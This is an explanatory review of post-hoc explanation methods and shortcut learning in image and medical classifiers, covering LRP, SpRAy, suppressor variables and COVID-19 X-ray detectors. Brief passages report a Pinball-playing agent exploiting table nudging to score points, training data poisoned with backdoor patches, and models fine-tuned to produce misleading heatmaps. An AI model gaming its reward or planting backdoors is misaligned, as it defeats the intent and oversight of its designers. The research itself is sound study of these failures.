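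In the hospital-tag model, f = 0.2s + 0.8t, two patients whose tagged scans show the same suspicious shadow on the lung both have s = t = 1. One has pneumonia (y = 1), and the other has a harmless scar from an old infection (y = 0). The model outputs 1 for both, with scores of 0.2 for the shadow and 0.8 for the tag. The prediction is wrong for the second patient, but its explanation is the same as for the first.

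Labels influence an explanation indirectly, because developers trained f on labelled examples, but those labels belong to other patients. A researcher could also attribute the model's error, rather than its output, to the features, and y would then enter the calculation. This can help with old cases, but for a new patient, anyone who had y would already know whether the prediction was right.

Chaszczewicz describes an extreme case in which researchers trained networks on images of handwritten digits with random labels. The networks did no better than guessing, yet many explanation methods produced heatmaps for them that looked much like those for a properly trained network.

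In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) separate faithfulness from reliability, which researchers check by comparing a model's predictions with what happened. A better result on one check does not make up for a missing result on the other. For example, a detailed account of a network's internal circuits provides more information than a heatmap, but the extra information is about the network. Like Durán and Jongsma, Oh and Jin accept that a model's good record can justify believing its next prediction.

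They also argue that the two checks together cannot show how the world works. Two models might never be wrong, even though one has the same internal structure as the process it predicts and the other reaches the same outputs by a different route. Both pass the reliability check and can be explained faithfully, but only the first model's explanation describes the process. A scientist cannot tell from the two checks which model she has, so she needs outside evidence of the kind Sullivan describes.

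### Sound reasons and right answers

Here, a model's reason for a prediction is sound if the prediction does not rely on a shortcut. Either kind of reason, sound or unsound, can lead to a right or wrong prediction. The table compares the tag model with the intended model, f = s, which ignores the tag.

| Model | Patient | Output | Reason | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = s | Pneumonia | 1.0 | sound | disease (right) |
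| f = s | Old scar that looks like pneumonia | 1.0 | sound | disease (wrong) |
| f = 0.2s + 0.8t | Pneumonia, tagged scan | 1.0 | unsound | disease (right) |
| f = 0.2s + 0.8t | Healthy lungs, tagged scan | 0.8 | unsound | disease (wrong) |

A model can use the right evidence and still be wrong, as with the old scar, because that evidence is sometimes misleading and might mislead a radiologist too.

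An experiment with real images shows that networks relying on a spurious shortcut can predict better than networks without it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 4,800 pictures of each. For one set of networks, they put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. For another, they put it on half the pictures of each animal, so that it carried no information about the label. On test images with the 80–20 pattern, the networks that had learned the shortcut reached an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.89 for the others. When the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, the shortcut networks fell to 0.79 and the others stayed at 0.89. Even without the watermark shortcut, then, networks ranked the cat as more dog-like than the dog in about one in nine cat–dog pairs.

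A network that relies on some incidental features could still pass external validation, as one relying on the tag would at a second hospital with the same habit. Oh and Jin give the example of how staff position patients for a chest X-ray. If sick patients are positioned differently from healthy ones at every hospital that researchers can test, a network could rely on posture instead of disease and pass every test. To detect this, researchers would need an image of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one, which they would have to create by editing or get from a ward that positions everybody the same way. The network may be good enough for a user who only wants correct predictions at those hospitals, at least until the positioning changes, but it would mislead a scientist who studied it to learn what the disease looks like.

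### A useful feature that looks like a shortcut

The scores for the tag model correctly reveal an unsound reason. Attribution can also make a sound reason look unsound. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two channels of brain recordings. The first channel contains the signal a researcher wants, y, mixed with a disturbance, d, such as the heartbeat. The second contains only the disturbance:

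x₁ = y + d
x₂ = d.

The best model subtracts the second channel from the first:

f = x₁ − x₂ = (y + d) − d = y.

The model's predictions are perfect. The second channel is a suppressor variable, a feature that is unrelated to the label but that a model correctly uses to cancel noise in another feature.

Suppose that y = 1 and d = 3, so the channels read 4 and 3 and the output is 1. Against a baseline of zero, x₁ gets a score of 4 and x₂ gets −3. The heartbeat has no connection with y, and the output equals y however strong the heartbeat is. The model would fail only if the two channels stopped recording the same disturbance. Someone who saw that the heartbeat channel's score was three times the size of the output might mistakenly report that the model had learned a shortcut.

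*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) explains that such a feature helps because x₂ is independent of y but becomes dependent on it given x₁. A reading of 3 on the second channel gives no information about y by itself, but combined with a reading of 4 on the first, it shows that y is 1.

A simple intervention test would seem to confirm the false report. If a researcher sets x₂ to zero and leaves x₁ alone, the output jumps from 1 to 4. In a real recording, however, a stronger heartbeat would change both channels at once and cancel out. Common tests of faithfulness also remove high-scoring features, then look for a drop in performance. In the 2026 paper, Haufe and colleagues point out that these tests therefore favour methods that highlight suppressors. They question what it means to say that a model "uses" a feature.

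In another example from the 2013 paper, the second channel again contains no information about the label, but the noise does not cancel completely. The best possible classifier gives this channel twice the weight of the informative one. With the values Haufe and colleagues chose, it mislabels about 1% of cases, while a classifier that uses only the informative channel mislabels about 7%. No rule could avoid the best classifier's remaining errors, so they are also wrong predictions made for a sound reason.

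Medical data can contain suppressors too. Suppose a disease affects blood pressure and is equally common at every age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model will correct for age, and an explanation will give age a score even though age alone does not predict the disease.

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, explain why this happens in layer-wise relevance propagation. The disturbance cancels when the model adds up its weighted inputs, but the method scores each input separately, so the disturbance remains in the scores. Haufe and colleagues list Shapley values, Integrated Gradients, LIME and counterfactual explanations among the other methods that give suppressors non-zero importance. Schuster and Boge propose trusting an explanation when different methods agree on it, but warn that the methods can agree and all be wrong.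 Here, several methods would agree that x₂ matters, and a reader could draw the same false conclusion from each.

Models that people can read have the same problem. In the sensor example, the whole model is visible (x₁ − x₂), but its weights do not show that x₂ is unrelated to y. Haufe and colleagues extend the point to models made of one curve per feature, such as the readable pneumonia model. A doctor who reads such a curve also needs to know how the features relate to each other in the data.

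One reply is that the score of −3 is correct. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that people want attributions for two purposes. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would change the bank's decision, so the scores should be true to the model and give credit only to features in its formula. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares less about one model than about the data, and may want to share credit among correlated genes, including some the model ignores. Chen and colleagues found that a different version of Shapley values worked better for each purpose.

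Neither version removes the false alarm in the sensor example, because x₂ still gets a non-zero score. If both channels average zero, the version that is true to the model gives them scores of 4 and −3. If y and d are normally distributed around zero with the same variance, the version that is true to the data gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5.

Haufe and colleagues respond by asking for formal notions of explanation correctness. They want researchers to find out what users need to know, define a problem whose solution would provide it, and only then design a method and test it on data for which the right explanation is known. One requirement they propose is the statistical association property. A method has this property if every feature to which it gives significant importance is statistically associated with the label:

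xⱼ gets significant importance ⇒ xⱼ and y are not independent.

Some methods can meet this requirement under stated conditions. For linear models, Haufe's group suggested replacing each weight with a value proportional to the covariance between that feature and the model's output (how the two vary together). In the sensor example, the output is y, so the covariance is positive for x₁ and zero for x₂. Kindermans and colleagues adapted the idea to deep networks, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) develops a later version, PatternLocal.

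The requirement prevents one kind of false alarm but does not identify shortcuts. At the first hospital, the tag is associated with disease as strongly as the lung signs are, so a method that meets the requirement could still highlight either. Haufe and colleagues call the requirement necessary but not sufficient. A researcher has to compare the feature with the labels in the data to tell a suppressor from a possible shortcut, and also has to know how the association arose to tell a shortcut from a genuine sign of disease.

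### How much a heatmap is worth as evidence

An explanation can still be evidence about whether a model is sound, and Bayes' rule shows how strong that evidence is. All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is sound and a 50% chance that it relies on a shortcut. The rule for updating the odds is

odds after = odds before × P(heatmap | sound) / P(heatmap | shortcut).

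Suppose a model is equally likely to be sound or to rely on a shortcut. If 90% of sound models and 60% of shortcut models give plausible heatmaps, a plausible heatmap multiplies the odds that the model is sound by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises the chance only from 50% to 60%. If the heatmap highlights a hospital tag for 5% of sound models and 40% of shortcut models, a highlighted tag multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.4, or one eighth, which lowers the chance from 50% to 11%.

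These changes only indirectly affect the chance that a prediction is correct. Suppose sound models are right about 90% of patients at a new hospital and shortcut models about 60%. Before anyone looks at a heatmap, the hospital should expect the model to be right 75% of the time. A plausible heatmap raises this to 78%, and one that highlights a tag lowers it to about 63%. The hospital would have to get the 90% and 60% figures from validation.

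A heatmap that highlights a tag is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a plausible heatmap is of a sound model, because few sound models highlight a tag but many shortcut models produce plausible heatmaps. The two would be equally strong evidence if only about 11% of shortcut models produced plausible heatmaps. A plausible heatmap would then multiply the odds that the model is sound by eight, raising the chance from 50% to 89%. Several plausible heatmaps from the same model don't provide evidence this strong, since a shortcut model that produces one will probably produce others for the same reason.

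The asymmetry would also vanish if a tag were highlighted equally often for models that rely on it and models that ignore it, because the highlight would then be no evidence at all. Clark and colleagues found something close to this when they tested five attribution methods on watermarked images. All five gave the watermarked area roughly twice the average importance, whether or not the watermark had been informative in training, and that difference in training explained at most 3% of the variation in the scores. The watermark scored even higher for networks that had never seen one in training. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mainly respond to bright or sharp-edged parts of the image. The result comes from average scores on one pair of animals, though a second study of image brightness pointed the same way. If it holds more widely, a highlighted tag should barely change the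 hospital's estimate until someone checks how often the same method highlights tags for models that ignore them.

A plausible heatmap is also worthless as evidence if developers trained the model to produce it. Baniecki and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a network that detects lung and chest abnormalities, rewarding one copy for heatmaps inside the region that radiologists had marked and another for heatmaps outside it. For one abnormality, a widening of the central part of the chest, both copies reached an AUC of 0.87, but the first copy's heatmap hit the marked region in 93% of cases and the second's in none. Someone comparing only the heatmaps would have thought the first copy far better.

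### When an explanation matches an established theory

The case for treating an explanation as support for a model's predictions is stronger when the explanation matches a theory that scientists have already tested. Suppose a network learns to predict the orbits of planets, and a faithful explanation shows that the network computes a gravitational force that falls with the square of the distance. Astronomers have tested that law on moons, comets and spacecraft. Their evidence would be a good reason to trust the network's prediction for a new comet, even though the network was tested only on planets.

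The match is also much stronger evidence than a heatmap that falls on the lung, because many shortcut models would highlight the lung but few would compute an inverse-square law by accident.

The argument needs three assumptions. First, the explanation must be faithful, and complete enough that nothing it leaves out will affect the new prediction. Second, the network must apply the same rule to the new input as to the inputs the researchers examined. Third, the theory must hold in the new conditions, which it may not, as physicists discovered with Newton's laws. Oh and Jin would add that the support for the prediction comes from the theory's record of tests, since the explanation alone cannot show that the rule is true. But the explanation still helps justify the prediction, because without it nobody would know that the theory's record applied to this network.

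Some researchers hope to predict how a network will behave on unfamiliar data even without such a theory. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) suggests that a full understanding of a model might make this possible. *Position* (2026), an essay on the study of how models train, proposes a test for whether an interpretation has identified a real mechanism. Researchers would check whether they can use the interpretation to predict the model's behaviour on data that preserve the mechanism but break the competing shortcuts.

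Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this test in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained hundreds of small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on artificial tasks for which several rules fitted the familiar data perfectly. From the networks' attention patterns on that data (which parts of the input each network drew on), they successfully predicted which rule each network would follow on unfamiliar data. But when they disabled parts of the networks, some of these patterns turned out to work against the rule they predicted. A pattern can therefore predict behaviour well without accurately showing what causes it. Even with a good prediction of what a network will do, a person still has to know which rule is correct to say whether its answers will be right.

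Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, come closer to predicting correctness. They extract the circuit, or small subnetwork, that a model uses to recognise each class of object. A model scores highly if its circuit for each class stays similar when the style of image changes, for example from photographs to sketches, and if it uses different circuits for different classes. Across 48 models, the rank correlation between this score and accuracy on a style of image left out of training was 0.88, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. The best of three older measures, which compare networks' activity instead of their circuits, reached 0.58.

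Banerjee and colleagues prove that their estimated ranking of models approaches the true ranking by accuracy as they sample more kinds of data, but only on the assumption that more accurate models always have higher scores. They support this assumption by measuring accuracy on labelled images, so confidence in the score depends on that validation. The score also ranks whole models, and even the highest-ranked model can be wrong about a particular image.

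## How do explanation methods expose a shortcut?

Researchers have to suspect a feature, such as a hospital tag, before they can test whether a model relies on it, and heatmaps can lead them to suspect features they had not thought to check. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists early examples, including a network that told wolves from huskies by the snow and another that had learned to associate a dumbbell with the arm lifting it. Most of the cases below come from an overlapping group of researchers in Berlin, who worked on one attribution method and then on ways to search thousands of its heatmaps at once.

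### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) begins with an ordinary forward pass. Each unit in the network, or neuron, adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the result, until the last layer produces a score for a class such as "horse". LRP then works backwards from this score, treating it as the output neuron's relevance and dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed.

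If neuron i has the value aᵢ, and its connection to neuron j has the weight wᵢⱼ, then its contribution to j is zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ. The basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ.

The fractions for each neuron j sum to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer and the input scores add up to the output.

Consider an invented network with two inputs, a horse's outline (value 1) and a source tag (value 2). Neuron A adds the two inputs together. Neuron B doubles the outline and subtracts half the tag. The output is the sum of the two neurons:

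A = 1 + 2 = 3
B = (2 × 1) − (0.5 × 2) = 1
output = 3 + 1 = 4.

On the way back, A starts with a relevance of 3 and B with 1, because those are their contributions to the output.

| Neuron | Relevance | Share for the outline | Share for the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The tag's share from B is negative because the tag lowered B's value. Heatmaps usually show positive relevance in red or yellow and negative relevance in blue.

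Researchers also use other versions of the rule, including one that divides relevance only among inputs that made a positive contribution. In the example, all of B's relevance then goes to the outline, so the outline and the tag each get a total of 2. The scores still add up to 4, but the tag's share rises from a quarter to a half, although the network and the image are the same. The size of a score therefore means little unless the reader knows which rule produced it. Someone looking for a shortcut may need less precision, since a tag that gets a large score under any reasonable rule is worth testing.

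### The horse tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to compare two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object. One was a deep network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and then adapted to the task. The other was a Fisher vector model, an older, non-deep classifier. It describes small patches of an image by their edges, summarises the patches in each region as a list of numbers, and applies a linear classifier to the list.

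The two models did almost equally well on horses. Their average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures that contain a horse above those that don't, was 81.6% for the deep network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector model. But the deep network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's highlighted the bottom left corner, where some pictures had a source tag. About one fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, and they came from the same online archive of horse photographs. Researchers had used the dataset as a benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

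Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse picture. The Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, whereas the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

The Fisher vector model also recognised boats mainly by the water beneath them, and it classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that it was prone to such rules because it summarised each region of the picture separately, and the small training set made certain regions unusually informative. The deep network had already been trained on many varied animals and vehicles in ImageNet. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing one of these factors at a time.

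Many of the horse pictures came from jumping competitions. According to the heatmaps, the Fisher vector model relied on the hurdles in these pictures, while the deep network used the horse and the rider's knees, which were easy to see because photographers had often taken the pictures from the front, in mid-jump. Test scores alone could have wrongly suggested that both models relied on hurdles, since both recognised horses more reliably when a hurdle was present.

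### Searching a whole class with SpRAy

Few people would look through thousands of heatmaps one by one, and those who did might miss a pattern that appears in only some of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to sort the heatmaps into groups. It works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image in a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a grid of 20 by 20 cells and added up the scores within each cell.
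3. Build a similarity graph by linking each heatmap to the few that resemble it most. For a class of n images, they used about log(n) neighbours.
4. Calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the graph, and use gaps between them to estimate how many clusters there are.
5. Sort the heatmaps into clusters and inspect examples from each.

For step 4, let W be a matrix with a 1 for each pair of linked heatmaps and a 0 for every other pair. Let D be a diagonal matrix that records how many links each heatmap has. The matrix to analyse is the graph Laplacian,

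L = D − W.

The number of zero eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian equals the number of completely separate groups in the graph. Suppose a class has only five heatmaps, three that highlight a horse and two that highlight a tag, and each heatmap is linked to all the others in its group but to none outside it. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3. The jump after the second eigenvalue shows that there are two groups.

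Real groups are rarely completely separate. If a weak link of 0.1 joined one horse heatmap to one tag heatmap, the second eigenvalue would rise to about 0.08, still clearly below the third. As the groups overlap more, this gap shrinks until it can no longer be used to count them.

When Lapuschkin and colleagues ran SpRAy on the Fisher vector model's heatmaps for horses, they found four clusters. In one, the model had used the horse and rider, and in another, hurdles and other equipment. In the other two it had used the tag, with upright and wide pictures in separate clusters because the tag's position on the grid differed between them. The deep network's heatmaps formed a single main group. Clustering the photographs themselves sorted them by colour and composition and did not reveal the tag.

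### The aeroplane borders

The researchers tested SpRAy on a shortcut they already knew about, the horse tag. SpRAy then revealed a shortcut they had missed in the deep network that had done so well on horses.

The network accepts only square images. To make a photograph square, the researchers scaled it down and filled the empty strips by copying the pixels along its edges. For photographs of aeroplanes in flight, this usually produced smooth blue strips. SpRAy found a small cluster of aeroplane pictures in which the heatmaps highlighted the top and bottom borders. Lapuschkin and colleagues had previously inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this pattern.

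They tested this finding by filling the strips in other ways. On aeroplane pictures, random noise lowered the network's aeroplane score the most. Plain sky blue lowered it much less on average, and slightly raised it in two of the examples they published. On pictures without aeroplanes, adding plain strips in a suitable colour tended to raise the score. The effect was stronger in wide pictures, with strips at the top and bottom, than in upright ones, with strips at the sides. This fits how people photograph aeroplanes, tilting the camera up until only sky remains above and below.

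The network used the borders, but the researchers say it did not mainly depend on them. Most of the positive relevance in aeroplane pictures fell on the aeroplanes themselves. The network may therefore recognise most aeroplanes correctly without the borders, but report one too often when a camera is pointing at an empty sky.

### A Pinball player that ignores the flippers

Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied networks that had learned to play Atari games, including one that played Video Pinball better than people do. As it trained, its heatmaps came to highlight a few high-scoring targets and not the flippers, the paddles that players normally use to hit the ball.

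The researchers looked at the games in which these heatmaps occurred and found that the network controlled the ball entirely by nudging the table. The game penalises excessive nudging, called a tilt, but the network had learned to stay below the limit. It moved the ball through a target at the top right exactly four times, which earned an extra ball, and then took it to a target on the left that it could trigger repeatedly.

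Whether this strategy is a shortcut depends on the task. If the task is to get a high score in this version of the game, the strategy is legitimate. The horse tag has no effect on whether an animal is a horse, but nudging moves the ball and earns points, and the tilt limit is one of the rules. Lapuschkin and colleagues accept that the strategy is rational in this sense, though they say people might regard it as cheating. If the task is to play pinball more generally, the strategy is a shortcut, because it depends on how much nudging this program allows. Lapuschkin and colleagues expect that a real table would tilt after a few strong movements, and that an update to the game could have the same effect.

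The designers rewarded the network only for points. If they also wanted it to use the flippers, their objective was incomplete, as in the cases Doshi-Velez and Kim describe. The heatmaps helped reveal what the network was doing, but people had to decide whether it was acceptable. A record of the network's button presses would also have shown that it hardly used the flippers, so this case is weaker evidence for the value of heatmaps than the aeroplane borders are.

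Heatmaps were more informative in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The researchers saved copies of a network at 200 stages of training and computed heatmaps for every copy on the same game frames. Relevance rose first on the ball, then on the paddle, and later at the sides of the wall, where the network was learning to dig a tunnel so that the ball would bounce around above the bricks. The score alone did not reveal these changes in strategy. Heatmaps based on gradients, which measure how much a small change to each pixel would alter the output, did not reveal them either. They highlighted the area around the ball but not the tunnel.

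### Searching a thousand classes

ImageNet's standard benchmark has 1,000 classes, too many to compare their eigenvalues by eye. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) therefore ranks the classes automatically by a separability score, τ, which is high when a class's clusters of heatmaps are far apart compared with the spread within each cluster. Researchers can then start with the highest-scoring classes.

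The search of a widely used network, VGG-16, turned up suspicious features in many classes, including these:

| Class | Feature that the heatmaps highlighted |
|---|---|
| Garbage truck | a watermark in the bottom left corner |
| Carton | Chinese characters in the centre, and a second watermark at the bottom right |
| Mountain bike | a grey border and a watermark |
| Laptop | the same computer-drawn lid, seen from the same angle |
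| Jigsaw puzzle | a pattern of puzzle-piece shapes |
| Stole | the heads of shop mannequins |
| Swimming trunks | men's upper bodies |

Anders and colleagues also report coloured plasters in ISIC 2019, a set of skin lesion images. They report shirt collars in Adience, a set of face photographs on which they studied a network that predicts a person's sex.

The watermarks, like the hospital tag, come from how the data was sampled, whereas swimming trunks often appear with bare torsos in real life. SpRAy cannot tell these cases apart. In the swimming trunks class, the two clusters that stood out most contained good pictures of trunks, and the torso cluster came third. Anders and colleagues conclude that a person still has to judge which clusters are problems.

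They checked the ranking by inspecting the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Within the top 20, a higher score was a strong sign of a suspicious feature. The researchers also found suspicious features among the bottom 20, so a low score did not guarantee that a class had none. The test used their own judgement of the pictures as the correct answer, so it could not count any shortcut they failed to recognise.

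SpRAy also missed a shortcut that researchers had planted. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks to read handwritten digits, colouring 20% of the training images of a different digit for each network. They then coloured every test image to see whether each network would mistake other digits for the digit coloured in its training. SpRAy clearly separated the coloured images for six of the ten digits. The networks for 2 and 4 seemed to have learned little or nothing from the colour, so SpRAy had little to find. But the network for 8 often mistook coloured digits for an 8, and its separability score was still close to zero.

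A cluster does not show how much a feature affects the network's predictions. When the researchers added the garbage truck watermark to every picture in a validation set, accuracy fell only slightly, but adding the jigsaw pattern made it collapse.

Another of their experiments helps explain why shortcuts are hard to find without heatmaps. Security researchers look for backdoors, which are patterns that an attacker plants in training images along with false labels, by searching for images that produce unusual activity inside a network. Anders and colleagues tested this method on two versions of a dataset. In one, they added a small grey patch to 10% of the images and relabelled those images as aeroplanes. The method detected them with an AUC of 1.0, a perfect score. In the other, they added the patch to a quarter of the real aeroplanes, as might happen with a natural shortcut, and the AUC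 was barely above 0.5, the value for guessing. A patched aeroplane still has the usual features of an aeroplane, so the network's overall activity is not unusual.

### Relevance inside the network

Clustering heatmaps works best when a feature appears in the same place across images. A watermark usually does, but a torso or a mannequin's head can appear anywhere.

LRP calculates relevance scores for the neurons in every layer, back to the pixels, and Anders and colleagues applied SpRAy to the intermediate scores as well. The laptop lids and the mountain bike borders separated most clearly in the pixel-level scores. The swimming trunks class separated best at an intermediate layer, where the network's representation of shapes depends less on their position.

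The researchers also combined LRP with the concept directions used in TCAV. They trained a small classifier to detect the suspected feature from a layer's activity, then ran LRP backwards from this classifier to see which pixels it used. For the mannequin heads, a classifier trained on an early layer used both the head and the stole. One trained on a later layer used the head almost exclusively, so its direction represented the concept better.

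The method worked less well for rounded picture corners, another feature of the stole class. Every picture with rounded corners also showed the same person in the same blue stole, so no classifier could learn from those examples alone which feature the researchers meant.

Later methods follow relevance through particular parts of a network. One of these, Concept Relevance Propagation, was built with software described in *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026). In the invented horse network, the ordinary scores are 3 for the outline and 1 for the tag, which makes the tag look minor. Relevance that passes through neuron A alone gives 1 to the outline and 2 to the tag. A researcher could therefore see that A depends mainly on the tag, which B's negative score for the tag had partly hidden in the total. Prototypical Concept-based Explanations, a related method,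 uses scores for such internal concepts to find the typical ways a network recognises a class. People still have to decide what each concept represents, usually by looking at example images.

### Models trained without labels

Many developers now build image classifiers on an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch for each task. The existing model has learned from a large collection without labels for that task, for example by matching pictures with captions, and developers train a small classifier on the numbers it produces for each picture. If the existing model emphasises the wrong features, many classifiers built on it may inherit the problem.

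Ordinary LRP explains a class score, but a model trained without labels may have no classes. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a variant called BiLRP to explain why a model treats two images as similar. BiLRP divides the similarity score among pairs of features, one from each image. If the model treats two X-rays as similar because both contain lettering, most of the score goes to pairs that connect the lettering in one to the lettering in the other.

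They tried this on PubMedCLIP, a model for medical images. To imitate the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when few scans were available, they combined 2,597 older chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), none showing COVID-19, with 535 from a newer public collection on GitHub. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP reached an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over patients with and without the disease. It classified every NIH scan correctly, but its accuracy on the GitHub scans was 75.2%, and it reported COVID-19 in 40% of the GitHub patients who did not have it.

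The BiLRP heatmaps suggested that PubMedCLIP treated pairs of COVID-19 scans as similar largely because both had written annotations. Comparing the two sources had already revealed that the classifier was unreliable, but that required knowing which source each scan came from, and BiLRP did not. The main BiLRP evidence the researchers present is two example pairs, which make the annotations a likely cause of the false alarms but don't show how many they caused.

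Kauffmann and colleagues also measured how much a shortcut lowered accuracy in general-purpose models. CLIP, which learns by matching images with text, rated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner. A classifier built on CLIP distinguished eight kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy, which fell to 80.5% when the researchers added the logo to every picture. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, relied on the trucks themselves.

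In pictures of fish, all three models (SimCLR, Barlow Twins and CLIP) emphasised the people and largely ignored the fish. When Kauffmann and colleagues kept only pictures containing people and balanced the numbers of each kind of fish, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. These drops are moderate, but an ordinary test would not have revealed them. The researchers attribute the emphasis on people to how the models learn. SimCLR and Barlow Twins train by matching crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle is often enough to make the match. CLIP trains by matching pictures with captions, and faces and lettering help it do so. These features may be useful for many later tasks and still be shortcuts for identifying fish.

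The researchers found a different kind of shortcut in a model that looks for manufacturing defects. It compares a picture x of a new product with pictures u₁, u₂ and so on of undamaged ones, and calculates

f(x) = softminⱼ ‖x − uⱼ‖²,

where softmin is a smooth version of the minimum. A product that doesn't closely resemble any undamaged one gets a high score. The heatmaps mostly highlighted the real defects, but part of the score came from the background, and it was not obvious why.

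Kauffmann and colleagues added a step that converts the picture into frequencies and back. This leaves the model's output unchanged but lets LRP score coarse and fine detail as well as pixels. The background's contribution came mainly from very fine detail. When they switched to a better resizing method, which smooths out such detail, the model missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, even though the picture quality had improved. A pixel heatmap alone would not have shown the cause, because the shortcut was a kind of detail that could occur anywhere in the picture.

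*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) reported shortcuts in models trained without labels for defect detection and similar tasks. It compared heatmaps with markings of the true defects and found that every model it tested sometimes relied on the wrong pixels, each in its own way. Kauffmann and colleagues, who published later, say they are the first to show that shortcuts are widespread in models trained without labels.

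### What the 2026 software automates

*Software for dataset-wide XAI* presents three free programs that carry out most of the steps in SpRAy. Zennit computes the heatmaps. The basic LRP rule gives noisy results in deep networks, so Zennit applies recommended rules to different types of layer. It also temporarily rearranges layers that the rules cannot handle directly. CoRelAy builds the similarity graph, calculates the eigenvalues and forms the clusters. It stores intermediate results, so researchers can change one step without repeating the earlier ones. ViRelAy shows each image as a point on a map, coloured by cluster, and users can select a group of points to see the images and their heatmaps.

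As a demonstration, Anders, Neumann and colleagues repeated the analysis of the Fisher vector model. The points for birds formed one fairly even cloud, while those for horses included several small, separate groups. When the researchers examined these groups, they again found the copyright tags, with a slightly different one in each group. The software had located the groups, but a person had to spot the tags and recognise that they have nothing to do with horses.

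The researchers also tested the software on shortcuts they had planted. They trained networks to distinguish ten pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and added a tiny grey box to half of the training images of one class in each pair. For comparison, they trained other networks on unaltered images. They then put the box on every test image of the other class in the pair. The networks trained with the box were consistently less accurate than those trained without it, so they had learned to rely on it. The separability score rose considerably for some pairs but not all, so a researcher who checked only high-scoring classes could have missed the box in the rest.

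## Which shortcuts have been found in medical AI?

Researchers have found most of the known shortcuts in medical AI by testing networks on patients from other hospitals or by comparing results across groups of patients, and they usually turned to heatmaps only afterwards. The main exception is a study of COVID-19 detectors, but even there the networks had done badly on outside data before anyone knew which features were responsible.

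### COVID-19 detectors trained on two collections

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) traced the training images to their sources. Developers had combined the two sources that Kauffmann and colleagues later used to test PubMedCLIP. The COVID-19 images came from the GitHub collection, largely copied from figures in scientific papers, and the others came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the collections, such as the style of lettering, coincided almost perfectly with the diagnosis, so a network could score well by recognising the collection and ignoring the lungs.

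Research groups had mostly published directions for building their models but not the trained models, as DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. DeGrave's team therefore built a representative network and many variations on it. Dataset I was modeled on the published work and combined 112,120 NIH images with 408 from GitHub. Dataset II was meant to be fairer. Its 96,270 images without COVID-19 came from a hospital in Valencia, Spain, and its 1,596 COVID-19 images came from hospitals in the same region. The team trained models on each dataset and tested them on both.

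| Training data | AUC on held-out images from the same dataset | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

For networks trained on Dataset I, the margin over guessing fell by about half, from 0.49 to 0.26. The Allen School (2021), the researchers' computer science department, reported this as accuracy falling by half. Dataset II did not solve the problem. Its two parts came from one region but from different periods and a different mix of hospitals, and the networks could evidently still tell them apart.

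DeGrave and colleagues considered other reasons for the drop. Simpler models had a similar gap, which suggests that model complexity was not the cause. The labels might also have differed in meaning, because X-rays chosen for publication probably show obvious disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and some of those patients' lungs may have looked normal. But when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19, the AUC on outside data rose only from 0.70 to 0.74.

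### What the heatmaps and generated images showed

To find out what the networks were using, the team made heatmaps with a method called Expected Gradients. The score for pixel i is

φᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ],

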